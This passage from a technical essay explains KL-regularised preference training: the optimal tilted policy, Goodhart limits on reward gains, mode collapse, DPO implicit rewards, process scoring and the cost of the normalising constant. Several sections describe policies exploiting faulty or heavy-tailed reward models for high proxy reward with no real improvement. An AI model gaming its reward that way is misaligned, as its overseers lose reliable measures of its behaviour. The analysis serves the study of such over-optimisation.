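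Their theory models true rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. By the Donsker–Varadhan formula, a divergence of K can raise the expected reward by at most $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$, and minimising over $t$ gives a limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Learning from $M$ comparisons imposes a separate limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$, where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A divergence much beyond $\log(pM)$ therefore adds no gain and risks over-optimisation. The second limit grows slowly with more data; when $p=1$, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 24%.

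A pool of 8,192 samples will usually miss any response much rarer than one in 8,192. That matters if the worst errors are very rare and very large.

### Rare responses with enormous errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the proxy reward into true value plus error. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.) Its main result concerns heavy-tailed errors, for which the probability of an error larger than $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$. If the errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

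The construction is simple. Pick a high threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of all responses scoring above it to $c/t$, scaling down the rest. These responses then contribute at least $c$ to the expected reward, at a divergence of roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P_{\text{ref}}(r>t)}.$$

Suppose that the reference policy exceeds a score of $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, and a second policy raises this probability to $c/t$, with $c=10$. At $t$ = 1,000, the probability rises from $10^{-9}$ to 1%, for a divergence of about 0.15. At $t$ = 100,000, it rises from $10^{-15}$ to 0.01%, for a divergence of only about 0.002. In both cases, outputs scoring above $t$ contribute at least 10 to the second policy's expected score. If the reference probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, the divergence would be about 10 in both cases.

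The policy in the second case behaves like the reference policy 99.99% of the time. If true value is light-tailed, its average under the policy must approach its average under the reference policy as the KL divergence shrinks. So a limit on KL divergence, however tight, can't exclude policies with a huge proxy reward and no real improvement.

If the objective penalises KL divergence instead of capping it, heavy-tailed rewards make Z infinite for every β, so there is no optimal policy. Kwa and colleagues think training would then be more likely to increase both reward and divergence than to find the low-divergence policies.

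A model with a limited context has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards are bounded and π* exists. But π* can still strongly favour a response with a faulty reward. At β = 1, a response with a reference probability of $10^{-9}$ and a spurious score of 1,000 would take almost all the probability, because always producing it incurs a KL penalty of only 20.7.

Optimising a faulty reward works much better when its errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. If error and true value are both normally distributed under the reference policy, π* raises the mean of each by its variance divided by β. With equal variances, half of the gain in proxy reward is a gain in true value, and true value keeps rising as β falls. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, with light-tailed, independent errors and no upper bound on true value, expected true value grows without limit as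 β goes to zero.

To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. On random tokens, the Pythia model's scores also looked normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. Llama gave the best one a log-probability of around −1,340, so using it 1% of the time would have added 13.35 to the KL divergence while raising the average reward by only about 0.02.

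This is decent evidence that those two models were not catastrophically exploitable, though the search covered a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. It leaves a puzzle, because independent light-tailed errors should not produce the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true value. In one of their examples, true value is normal with variance 1, and the proxy is exact except when true value lies between −1 and 1, where it has added noise of variance 4. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from these middling responses, so selecting for them cannot push the average true value above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, since among the middling responses a higher true value makes an extreme score more likely.)

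Other work on Goodhart's law supports this conclusion. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines whether over-optimising the measure is useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, and finds that how the two are related also matters. For language models, this relationship is probably a more pressing problem than the tail, and a KL penalty does not change it.

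### Common answers crowd out rare ones

Even a flawless reward can lead to a narrow optimum. If two responses have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities is the same under π* as under the reference policy, whatever the value of β. Suppose a mathematics problem has two correct solutions, and the reference policy produces one 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time. Training can remove all the wrong answers, but the first solution will still be 15 times as likely as the second.

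GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, base their argument on this fact and on the exponential effect of reward gaps. (Mode collapse means that a model settles on one or a few kinds of answer.) At β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 between two answers multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward answer by about $10^{43}$. They conclude that the loss of diversity often comes from correctly optimising the stated objective.

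The formula also implies that two responses are equally likely when their reward gap equals β times the log of their reference odds. In a toy problem with 100 possible outputs, GX-Chen and colleagues used this to predict that the optimal policy's most likely output would switch from a common one with reward 0.75 to a rarer one with reward 1 as β fell below about 0.132. The trained policy switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

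They then asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random and rewarded both answers equally. Across a range of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the starting model favoured. π* explains only part of this failure. The exact optimum would have kept the starting odds between 1 and 2, so any run that settled entirely on 2 moved away from it. Random drift during training seems a likelier cause of the final collapse.

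Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward of every response that scores above a chosen threshold. It picks the good response $z$ with the highest reference probability as an anchor, and gives each good response $y$ the reward

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The extra term exactly cancels the reference policy's preference. In the two-solution example, where both rewards are 1 and β = 0.1, it would raise the rarer solution's reward to 1.27, making the two equally likely.

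With MARA, many runs on the 1-or-2 task gave both answers almost equally often. The effect was smaller on creative chat prompts with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.01 for the starting model, 3.88 after ordinary training with one standard algorithm, and 4.14 or 4.62 with MARA, depending on the direction of the KL penalty. The standard errors were about 0.25, so ordinary training had hardly reduced this measure. A measure of diversity in meaning did fall, from 0.220 to 0.192, and MARA didn't restore it. In a drug-design task, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules (6,834 against 6,569 at one threshold), but they were not clearly more varied.

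MARA also has a conceptual problem, because its target is uniform over good responses rather than over good ideas. An idea that can be worded in a million ways would get a million times the probability of an idea with only one wording.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes mode collapse to the objective. It argues that the KL term only counteracts the tendency to collapse and needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability.

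### Does the penalty preserve diversity?

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) defends the penalty more strongly than Korbak and colleagues did. It concludes that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse because π* gives a nonzero probability to every response that the reference policy could produce. But a nonzero probability is not enough to prevent collapse, since nobody will ever see a response with a probability of $10^{-43}$.

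The experimental evidence for the penalty is stronger. In *SuperHF* (2023), a model trained without the penalty produced nearly identical completions. With a coefficient of 0.35, the completions were almost no more similar to each other than the base model's, but the reward was slightly lower. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that raising β from 0.05 to 0.075 increased diversity and lowered the reward-model score. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds the same trade-off between diversity and reward in theory, and adds that keeping a weak base model close to its starting point may hinder learning.

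None of this contradicts GX-Chen and colleagues, because a penalised policy can be much more varied than an unpenalised one and still less varied than the reference policy. In the original three-response example, two independent draws from the reference policy match 38% of the time. Two draws from π* match 40% of the time at β = 1 and 67% at β = 0.5, and with no penalty they always match.

But "designed to mode collapse" is too strong as a general description. If the reference policy splits 90–10 between two answers and the rarer one scores higher by β log 9, π* splits evenly between them. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that whether π* is too concentrated depends on the reward, the reference policy and the target range of human responses.

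The reward may itself favour common answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, find that annotators systematically prefer familiar text, and argue that this plays a central role in mode collapse. In the closed form, such a bias would add to the higher probability that the reference model already gives common answers. If the reward model adds $s\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ to the rewards of otherwise equal responses, their optimal probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+s/\beta}$. With $s=\beta$, reference odds of 15 to 1 become 225 to 1, and lowering β with $s$ fixed raises them further.

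## How does a policy reveal the reward it is optimal for?

The formula for π* gives the best policy for a given reward, and it also works in reverse. Taking the logarithm of both sides, multiplying by β and rearranging leaves the reward on its own:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. Anyone who has both models can compute it from just the probability that each gives to the response. The second term is hard to compute, but it is the same for all responses to a prompt.

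In the three-response example, with β = 1, the inversion gives these values:

| Response | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Implicit reward | After adding β log Z = 1.027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.179 | −1.027 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.292 | −0.027 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.529 | 0.973 | 2 |

We can recover the gaps of 1 between the rewards from the two models' probabilities for A, B and C, but not the rewards' absolute level. The original rewards could have been 0, 1 and 2 or 100, 101 and 102.

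### Why the lost level does not matter

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, so that $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+f(x)$. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt and subtracting 3 from the reward of every response to another gives an equivalent reward. They prove two lemmas about such rewards.

Lemma 1 is that equivalent rewards predict the same preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, only reward differences matter, so $f(x)$ cancels. The proof also covers the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. In that model, people pick their favourite response with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, then pick the next from those that remain in the same way, and so on. Adding $f(x)$ to the rewards multiplies the numerator and denominator of each probability by $e^{f(x)}$, which cancels. For example,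 people would rank C first 66.5% of the time whether the rewards for A, B and C were 0, 1 and 2 or 5, 6 and 7.

By Lemma 2, equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy. Adding $f(x)$ to the reward multiplies every reweighted value $\pi_{\text{ref}}e^{r/\beta}$ and their total, $Z$, by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, so the probabilities don't change. The lemma also follows because every policy's objective at prompt $x$ rises by exactly $f(x)$, so the same policy remains optimal.

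Together, the lemmas mean that the part of the reward that comparisons cannot determine is also a part that the optimal policy doesn't depend on. Theorem 1 adds that the implicit reward can express everything else. It assumes that β is positive and that the reference policy gives every response some probability. Then every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

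for some policy π. To prove it, take any reward in the class and subtract β log Z(x). This depends only on the prompt, so the result is in the same class. By the inversion, the result is β times the log-ratio of that reward's optimal policy to the reference policy.

Each class contains only one such reward. Suppose two policies, π and π′, correspond to rewards of this form in the same class, and the rewards differ by $f(x)$. Then $\pi'(y\mid x)=\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{f(x)/\beta}$ for every response. Summing over the responses gives 1 on the left and $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ on the right, so $f(x)$ is zero and the two policies are the same.

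So the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 does the choosing. It picks out the reward in each class for which

$$\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}=1,$$

which means that Z = 1 and the best value of the objective is zero. In the example, 0.5 × e^(−1.027) + 0.3 × e^(−0.027) + 0.2 × e^(0.973) is indeed 1. The zero point of this reward always lies between two averages. The average implicit reward is −0.327 under the reference policy and 0.323 under π*.

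Theorem 1 is about which rewards a log-ratio can express. It does not show that people's preferences come from a single reward, or that a particular network can represent the policy the theorem requires.

### What the log-ratio leaves out

Implicit rewards are not comparable across prompts. Suppose a second prompt has the same reference probabilities but rewards of 10, 11 and 12. Its implicit rewards are again −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973. The worst response to the second prompt has a reward of 10 and an implicit reward of −1.027, while the best response to the first has a reward of 2 and an implicit reward of 0.973. Ranking the two by implicit reward would put them in the wrong order, and correcting the order would require the value of Z for each prompt.

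The policy also doesn't reveal the scale of the rewards unless β is known. Doubling both the rewards and β leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so the probabilities determine only the ratio of each reward gap to β. The scale can be recovered from human choices if they follow Bradley–Terry. If people prefer C to B 73% of the time, the reward gap between them is 1. The difference in log-ratios is also 1, so β must be 1.

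The inversion also assumes that the policy is optimal. Suppose training stopped early, at probabilities of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45 for A, B and C. At β = 1, the implicit rewards would be −0.69, 0 and 0.81. The gaps between them are 0.69 and 0.81, whereas the gaps in the training reward were 1 each. The early policy is exactly optimal for these implicit rewards. Any policy that gives every response some probability is optimal for some reward, however it was trained. A log-ratio is therefore weak evidence of what a model's developers rewarded, unless separate evidence shows that training came close to its optimum.

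### The reward of each token

A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so its implicit reward is too. *From r to Q\** (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows what each token's term in that sum means when the policy is optimal.

The earlier formula for the optimal next token, which multiplies its reference probability by $Z(y_{\le t})/Z(y_{<t})$, leads there quickly. Define the value of a partial response as $V(y_{\le t})=\beta\log Z(y_{\le t})$, the best that the objective can do from that point. Taking logarithms gives

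$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}=V(y_{\le t})-V(y_{<t}).$$

The log-ratio of a token is its advantage, the change in value that the token brings. The value of a complete response is its reward. Summing the log-ratios over a response cancels the intermediate values and leaves the reward minus β log Z(x), the value at the start.

In a two-token example, A and B share their first token, as before, and C starts with a different token that has only one possible continuation. The value is 1.027 at the start, 0.497 after the shared token and 2 after C's first token.

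| Response | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.497 − 1.027 = −0.530 | 0 − 0.497 = −0.497 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.497 − 1.027 = −0.530 | 1 − 0.497 = 0.503 | −0.027 |
| C | 2 − 1.027 = 0.973 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0.973 |

The shared token has a negative score because choosing it gives up C. B's second token has a positive score because it avoids A. C's second token scores zero, since there was no alternative.

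The result holds only if the policy is optimal for the penalised objective, with the same β and reference policy as in the log-ratio. Each token must also determine the next state, which is true for text because the next state is the old text with the token added. When two responses are compared, the starting value cancels only if both are complete and answer the same prompt.

Changing the penalty changes what the log-ratio measures. In *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) multiply each token's log-probability by a weight λ so that models learn more from parts of an image they tend to overlook. At the optimum, the weighted log-ratio equals the usual advantage minus β times the amount by which λ exceeds its average.

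Token log-ratios also can't show when a reward arrived. *From r to Q* allows a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ for each token $a_t$ in state $s_t$ (the prompt and the text so far), and derives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t),$$

where $V^*$ counts only what is still to come and is zero at the end. Imagine paying 5 for the shared token and taking 5 back at the second token of A or B. The totals are unchanged, and so are π* and every number in the table. Reinforcement learning researchers call this potential-based reward shaping, and it extends the equivalence of rewards from prompts to partial responses.

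Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that this matters when people judge unfinished reasoning. The shaping term cancels between complete responses to the same prompt but need not cancel between partial ones. They propose scoring partial text by its regret, which is how far a step, followed by the continuation its author would produce, falls short of the best possible, because the shaping term drops out of this score. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, their method had a length-adjusted win rate of 55.1% on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, against 32.9% for DPO. But KTO, which learns from single responses labelled good or bad and does not use regret, reached 52.3%, so the theory may explain only a small part of the gain.

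### Do trained models assign credit to the right tokens?

*From r to Q* gives one example, using a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. It takes a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changes the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The token log-ratios identified both errors, while the scores of the other tokens changed little. This is encouraging, but the example is hand-picked, which invites a favourable reading, and the paper describes it as qualitative.

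They also tested beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step. At the optimum, the log-probability of a partial response, times β, equals its value plus β times its log-probability under the reference policy, minus a constant. Searching for probable text under π* is therefore also a search for valuable text, with no separate value model. Keeping five partial responses raised the DPO models' win rates against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10–15%, with GPT-4 as the judge. With more than five, responses became much longer and win rates fell, which they take as a sign of over-optimisation.

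### Scoring reasoning steps without step labels

The most practical use of the token-level reading is to score the steps of a solution. A process reward model scores each step, while an outcome reward model scores only the finished answer. Training a process reward model normally requires a label for every step. Math-Shepherd generates these labels automatically by sampling several continuations from each step and checking how many reach the right answer, which takes a lot of compute.

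Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, point out that a log-ratio trained only on finished answers already provides step scores. For a trained model $\pi_\theta$ with implicit reward $r_\theta$, they prove that

$$\sum_{i\le t}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid y_{<i})}=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}\,\big|\,y_{\le t}\big].$$

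The score of a partial solution is thus an exponential average of the implicit reward over the ways the reference model might finish it. A step's score is the change in this average. This identity requires only that the probabilities of all continuations add up to 1 under $\pi_\theta$, whereas the advantage result requires $\pi_\theta$ to be optimal.

The exponential average always lies between the ordinary average and the maximum. After the shared token in the example, the ordinary average reward of the reference policy's continuations is 0.375 and the highest is 1. The exponential average is 0.40 at β = 5, 0.50 at β = 1 and 0.90 at β = 0.1. Yuan and colleagues argue that the ordinary average is too low when a weak model fails to finish good solutions, and that the maximum is too high, so a value in between could be more accurate. That seems plausible, but the exponential average is taken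 over the *implicit* reward, and the identity holds even if that reward is wrong.

To test the idea, they trained scorers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 33,000 mathematics problems, with eight sampled solutions to each and no step labels. The scorers then picked the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions from each of three language models, judging each solution by its lowest-scoring step. The scorer trained with the DPO loss picked correct solutions 50.4% of the time on average, compared with 47.8% for their own version of Math-Shepherd and 49.1% for the best open process reward models. A scorer trained on individual right-or-wrong labels with a cross-entropy loss reached 48.4%. Math-Shepherd needed about 38.8 times as much computation to develop.

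Two further results are harder to reconcile with the theory. Dropping the reference model, which is equivalent to assuming it gives all tokens equal probability, caused little or no loss of accuracy. In the three-response example, this assumption would shrink the reward gaps from 1 and 1 to 0.49 and 0.59 but keep the order. The starting model had already been through preference training and scored 45.8% without further training, which suggests that much of the signal may come from the starting model's own probabilities.

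The DPO-trained scorer was also a poor policy. Its accuracy at solving problems itself was 25.8%, down from 45.2% for the starting model. If its implicit reward were accurate for every response, it should have been much better than the starting model, because it is the optimal policy for that reward. So the log-ratios ranked the sampled solutions well, but the model gave too much probability to bad responses outside the sample. KTO produced the weakest of the four main scorers, but the only one that solved problems more accurately than the starting model, at 46.6%.

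Picking the best complete solution is also an indirect test of step scores. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, argue that training constrains only each response's total score and leaves its division among steps largely open. In the three-response example, suppose the training data compare only A with C, and the model learns the right gap of 2 between them. It could still give B a probability of 90%, leaving 2.5% for A and 7.5% for C. The first token shared by A and B would then score 0.15 and C's first token −0.98, whereas the correct scores are −0.53 and 0.97. The model would rank A and C correctly but their first tokens in the wrong order.

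Gao, Chen and colleagues instead train the score of every partial solution directly, using the final result as the label for each. They compared scorers built on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate errors in a solution. Theirs had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed errors and false alarms) of 39.1, against 27.8 for the DPO-trained scorer and 25.4 for the cross-entropy version. The difference was much smaller when picking complete solutions, at 28.1% against 25.1% and 26.3%. One would expect this pattern if the totals were roughly right and the step scores unreliable, though a model this small may not be representative. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) examines why log-ratio rewards can also be less accurate than ordinary reward models on unfamiliar data.

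Yuan and colleagues found no benefit from adding Math-Shepherd's step labels, but this may not contradict the point above. They warn that the labels were noisy, and they measured the effect only on picking complete solutions.

Implicit step scores can still help when they supplement a reliable final reward. PRIME, described in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), keeps retraining the scorer on the policy's latest attempts and combines its token scores with the final result. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapt the idea to agents in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*. They consider token scores too fine-grained for long tasks, so they sum the log-ratios over each complete action. They use the previous version of the policy as the reference.

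On WebShop, a simulated shopping task, their agent succeeded 86.5% of the time. The best competing method scored 84.1%, a difference within the variation between runs. PRIME scored 81.5%, and training on final results alone with the same underlying algorithm gave 77.4%. On a visual puzzle game, the success rate rose from 86.3% to 91.7%. Their policy training has no KL penalty, so the closed form motivates the step scores but does not describe the resulting policy.

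### Which other penalties permit the inversion?

The log-ratio comes from the choice of reverse KL as the penalty. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, work out the inversion for a wider family, the f-divergences:

$$D_f(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right),$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Let $u=\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. As with the net rewards under reverse KL, every response with positive probability has the same value of $r(y)-\beta f'(u)$ at the optimum. Calling this common value λ gives

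$$r(y)=\beta f'(u)+\lambda.$$

Since λ is the same for every response to a prompt, it cancels from reward differences, just as β log Z does. Wang and colleagues show that the inversion covers all responses if $f'$ is invertible and zero is outside its domain. In the cases where it does, $f'(u)$ goes to minus infinity as $u$ approaches zero. Giving a little probability to a response that has none then always raises the objective, so the optimal policy gives every response some probability.

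| Penalty | Reward, up to a constant for each prompt | Inversion for every response? |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | $\beta\log u$ | Yes |
| Forward KL | $-\beta/u$ | Yes |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\beta\log\frac{2u}{1+u}$ | Yes |
| α-divergence, 0 < α < 1 | $\beta(1-u^{-\alpha})/\alpha$ | Yes |
| Chi-squared | $2\beta(u-1)$, only where $u>0$ | No |
| Total variation | None, because $f'$ takes only two values | No |

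Forward KL swaps the order of the two policies in the divergence. In the three-response example with β = 1, its optimal policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.212, 0.222 and 0.566. Finding these probabilities requires solving for λ numerically, but recovering the reward gaps from them does not. The formula $-1/u$ gives −2.353, −1.353 and −0.353, which have the correct gaps of 1. Applying the ordinary log-ratio to this policy would give gaps of 0.55 and 1.34, so recovering the reward gaps requires knowing which penalty the policy is optimal for, as well as its β.

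The inversion can fail with a chi-squared penalty. At β = 0.25, the optimal policy gives A zero probability, B 36% and C 64%. The reward gap between B and C can still be recovered, but A's exact reward cannot, because any reward up to 0.4 would give A zero probability.

Wang and colleagues trained the same 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with several of these penalties on Anthropic's dialogue data. Reverse KL had the highest alignment accuracy, at 67.2%, but the least varied responses. Jensen–Shannon was almost as accurate, at 66.8%, and its responses were slightly more varied. Forward KL produced the most varied responses, but its accuracy was only 54.3%. On another benchmark, however, GPT-4 preferred the Jensen–Shannon model's responses to the reverse KL model's. The inversion allows training with any of these four penalties without a separate reward model, but it gives no reason to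 prefer one of them.

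## Why is the normalising constant hard to compute, and how do methods deal with it?

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{100}=10^{500}$ possible 100-token responses, and Z(x) includes a term for each. When the inversion is used to compare two responses to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels. But it still appears when computing the probability of a single response under π*, or when fitting a policy to a single scored response.

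The number of terms is not the whole difficulty, because Z is also an average over responses from the reference policy:

$$Z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

A small sample can estimate an average over a huge population well, provided that no rare member dominates the average. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 1, every term in the average is between 1 and 2.72, and 1,000 samples estimate Z with a typical error of less than 0.03.

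### When the sample misses what matters

Suppose instead that one response in a million has a reward/β of 20 and the rest have 0. Then Z is 0.999999 + 10⁻⁶ × e²⁰, or about 486. The rare responses contribute 99.8% of this sum, so they have 99.8% of the probability under π*.

A batch of 1,000 samples from the reference policy has a 99.9% chance of containing none of the rare high-reward responses, in which case the estimate of Z is exactly 1. Every sample in such a batch has the same reward, so the error can't be detected from the batch. Most of the remaining batches contain one rare response, which makes the estimate about 485,000, roughly a thousand times too high. The estimate equals Z on average, but a single batch almost never gives a value close to Z.

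Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a general rule. Importance sampling estimates averages under a target distribution using samples from another distribution, weighting each sample by the ratio of its two probabilities. With π* as the target and samples from the reference policy, the number of samples needed is roughly

$$\exp\big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

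as long as the log of the ratio doesn't vary much under π*. To prove that fewer samples are not enough, they consider the average of a function that always equals 1. The importance-sampling estimate of that average is the estimated Z divided by the true Z, so their hardest case is the estimation of Z itself.

In the example, the divergence is 0.998 × 20 − log 486 = 13.77, which gives about 960,000 samples. The estimates only begin to work at roughly this number. A million samples still have a 37% chance of including none of the rare responses, and getting the typical error down to 10% takes about 100 million. In the three-response example at β = 1, the divergence is 0.323 and the rule gives 1.4 samples.

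The number of samples needed grows quickly as β falls. If rewards are normally distributed under the reference policy with a standard deviation of 1, the divergence is $1/(2\beta^2)$. This is 0.5 at β = 1 and 50 at β = 0.1, for which the rule gives about 5 × 10²¹ samples, give or take several orders of magnitude. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, estimate about 10⁴⁰ for the same case. Their estimate is higher because they require a reasonable signal-to-noise ratio, which depends heavily on the rarest and largest weights. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the KL divergence averages the logarithms of the weights, which reduces the influence of these extreme values.

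Nobody can draw either number of samples. But assuming a normal distribution probably exaggerates the problem, since at β = 0.1 it implies that the average reward under π* is ten standard deviations above the reference policy's. A real reward model may not give any response a score that high.

Even if we knew Z exactly, we would still have to find the better responses. A Z of 486, for example, would imply that some responses were much better than those in the sample, but not which ones.

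### The same sum at every token

The formula derived earlier can be used to sample from π* one token at a time by adjusting the reference policy's token probabilities, but it requires the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over every possible continuation of each candidate token. For the first of 100 tokens, the exact calculation needs 100,000 of these averages, one per candidate, each over 10⁴⁹⁵ continuations. Even the last token requires scoring 100,000 complete responses.

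Suppose that the rare responses in the example result from three choices in a row, each of which the reference policy makes 1% of the time. After the right first choice, one continuation in 10,000 produces a rare response, so the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ there is about 48,500. π* therefore makes this choice with probability 0.01 × 48,500/486, or 99.8%. The choice's value depends entirely on what might follow, but a sample of 1,000 continuations would include a rare response only about one time in ten.

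### How much a good base model helps

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, ask whether a cleverer algorithm could find rare good responses cheaply. They measure coverage by the largest factor by which π* raises the probability of any response:

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

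A large coefficient means poor coverage. The coefficient is about 998,000 in the one-in-a-million example, and it cannot exceed $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards.

Their results apply to a simplified class of policies whose log-ratio to the reference policy is, apart from the normalising constant, linear in $d$ features of the response. They count the responses an algorithm generates separately from those it has scored, because a human label or a formal check may require much more resources than generating a response.

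The main lower bound is on generation. With rewards that differ by at most 1 and enough features (at least $1/\beta^3$), an algorithm must either have a sizeable fraction of all possible responses scored or generate at least on the order of

$$\min\big\{C_{\text{cov}},\,e^{1/(2\beta)}\big\}$$

responses. The proof hides one good response among many. The algorithm can keep sampling from the reference policy until the response turns up, which takes about $C_{\text{cov}}$ draws. Or it can search for a policy that produces the response often, which takes a number of attempts exponential in $d$.

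Poor coverage does not have to increase the number of scores an algorithm needs. Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, generates many responses but at first requests scores only for pairs whose features differ enough from those it has already scored. The number of scores it needs does not depend on $C_{\text{cov}}$, but the number of responses it generates grows in proportion to it. Producing each response from the resulting policy also takes about $C_{\text{cov}}$ draws from the reference policy. The algorithm estimates a normalising constant and accepts each draw with a probability proportional to its exponentiated reward.

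Coverage can be much better when measured per token than per response. In the three-choice example, π* raises the probability of each right choice by a factor of about 100, but that of the whole response by a factor of about a million. Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm, for which the amount of computation depends on the token-level factor. They regard it as a proof of concept, since it assumes that π* has a simple linear form at every token, which doesn't follow from a simple form for whole responses.

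Real networks are not linear in a fixed set of features, so these bounds don't give the sample sizes needed for an actual training run. But the idea behind the lower bound probably still applies: training can make a rare response common only if the model samples it at some point, or if the scores of other responses suggest that it would score well.

### Policy-gradient reinforcement learning

Policy-gradient methods, which include PPO, avoid Z by sampling from the policy in training instead of the reference policy. Z enters the objective only through the constant $\beta\log Z$, which drops out of the gradient:

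$$\nabla J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\Big(r(x,y)-\beta\,\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\Big].$$

The large bracket contains the net reward. Each update raises the probability of sampled responses with above-average net reward and lowers that of the others. As the policy improves, it produces more of the responses that π* favours, so many small updates can lead it to responses that the reference policy would almost never produce.

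This requires some reward for partial progress. In the one-in-a-million example, all the common responses score the same, so if a batch from the reference policy contains no rare response, every net reward is zero and so is the update. If each right choice earned a little reward, the policy could learn the first, then the second and then the third.

Policy-gradient training also needs fresh responses throughout. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) point out in *REBEL* that PPO has to hold four models in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a critic, a network that predicts rewards to make the updates less noisy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes the critic and instead compares several responses to the same prompt.

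### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. It requires no training, and users don't need Z, β or access to the model's probabilities.

Its divergence from the reference policy has a simple limit:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{best-of-}n}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\le\;\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

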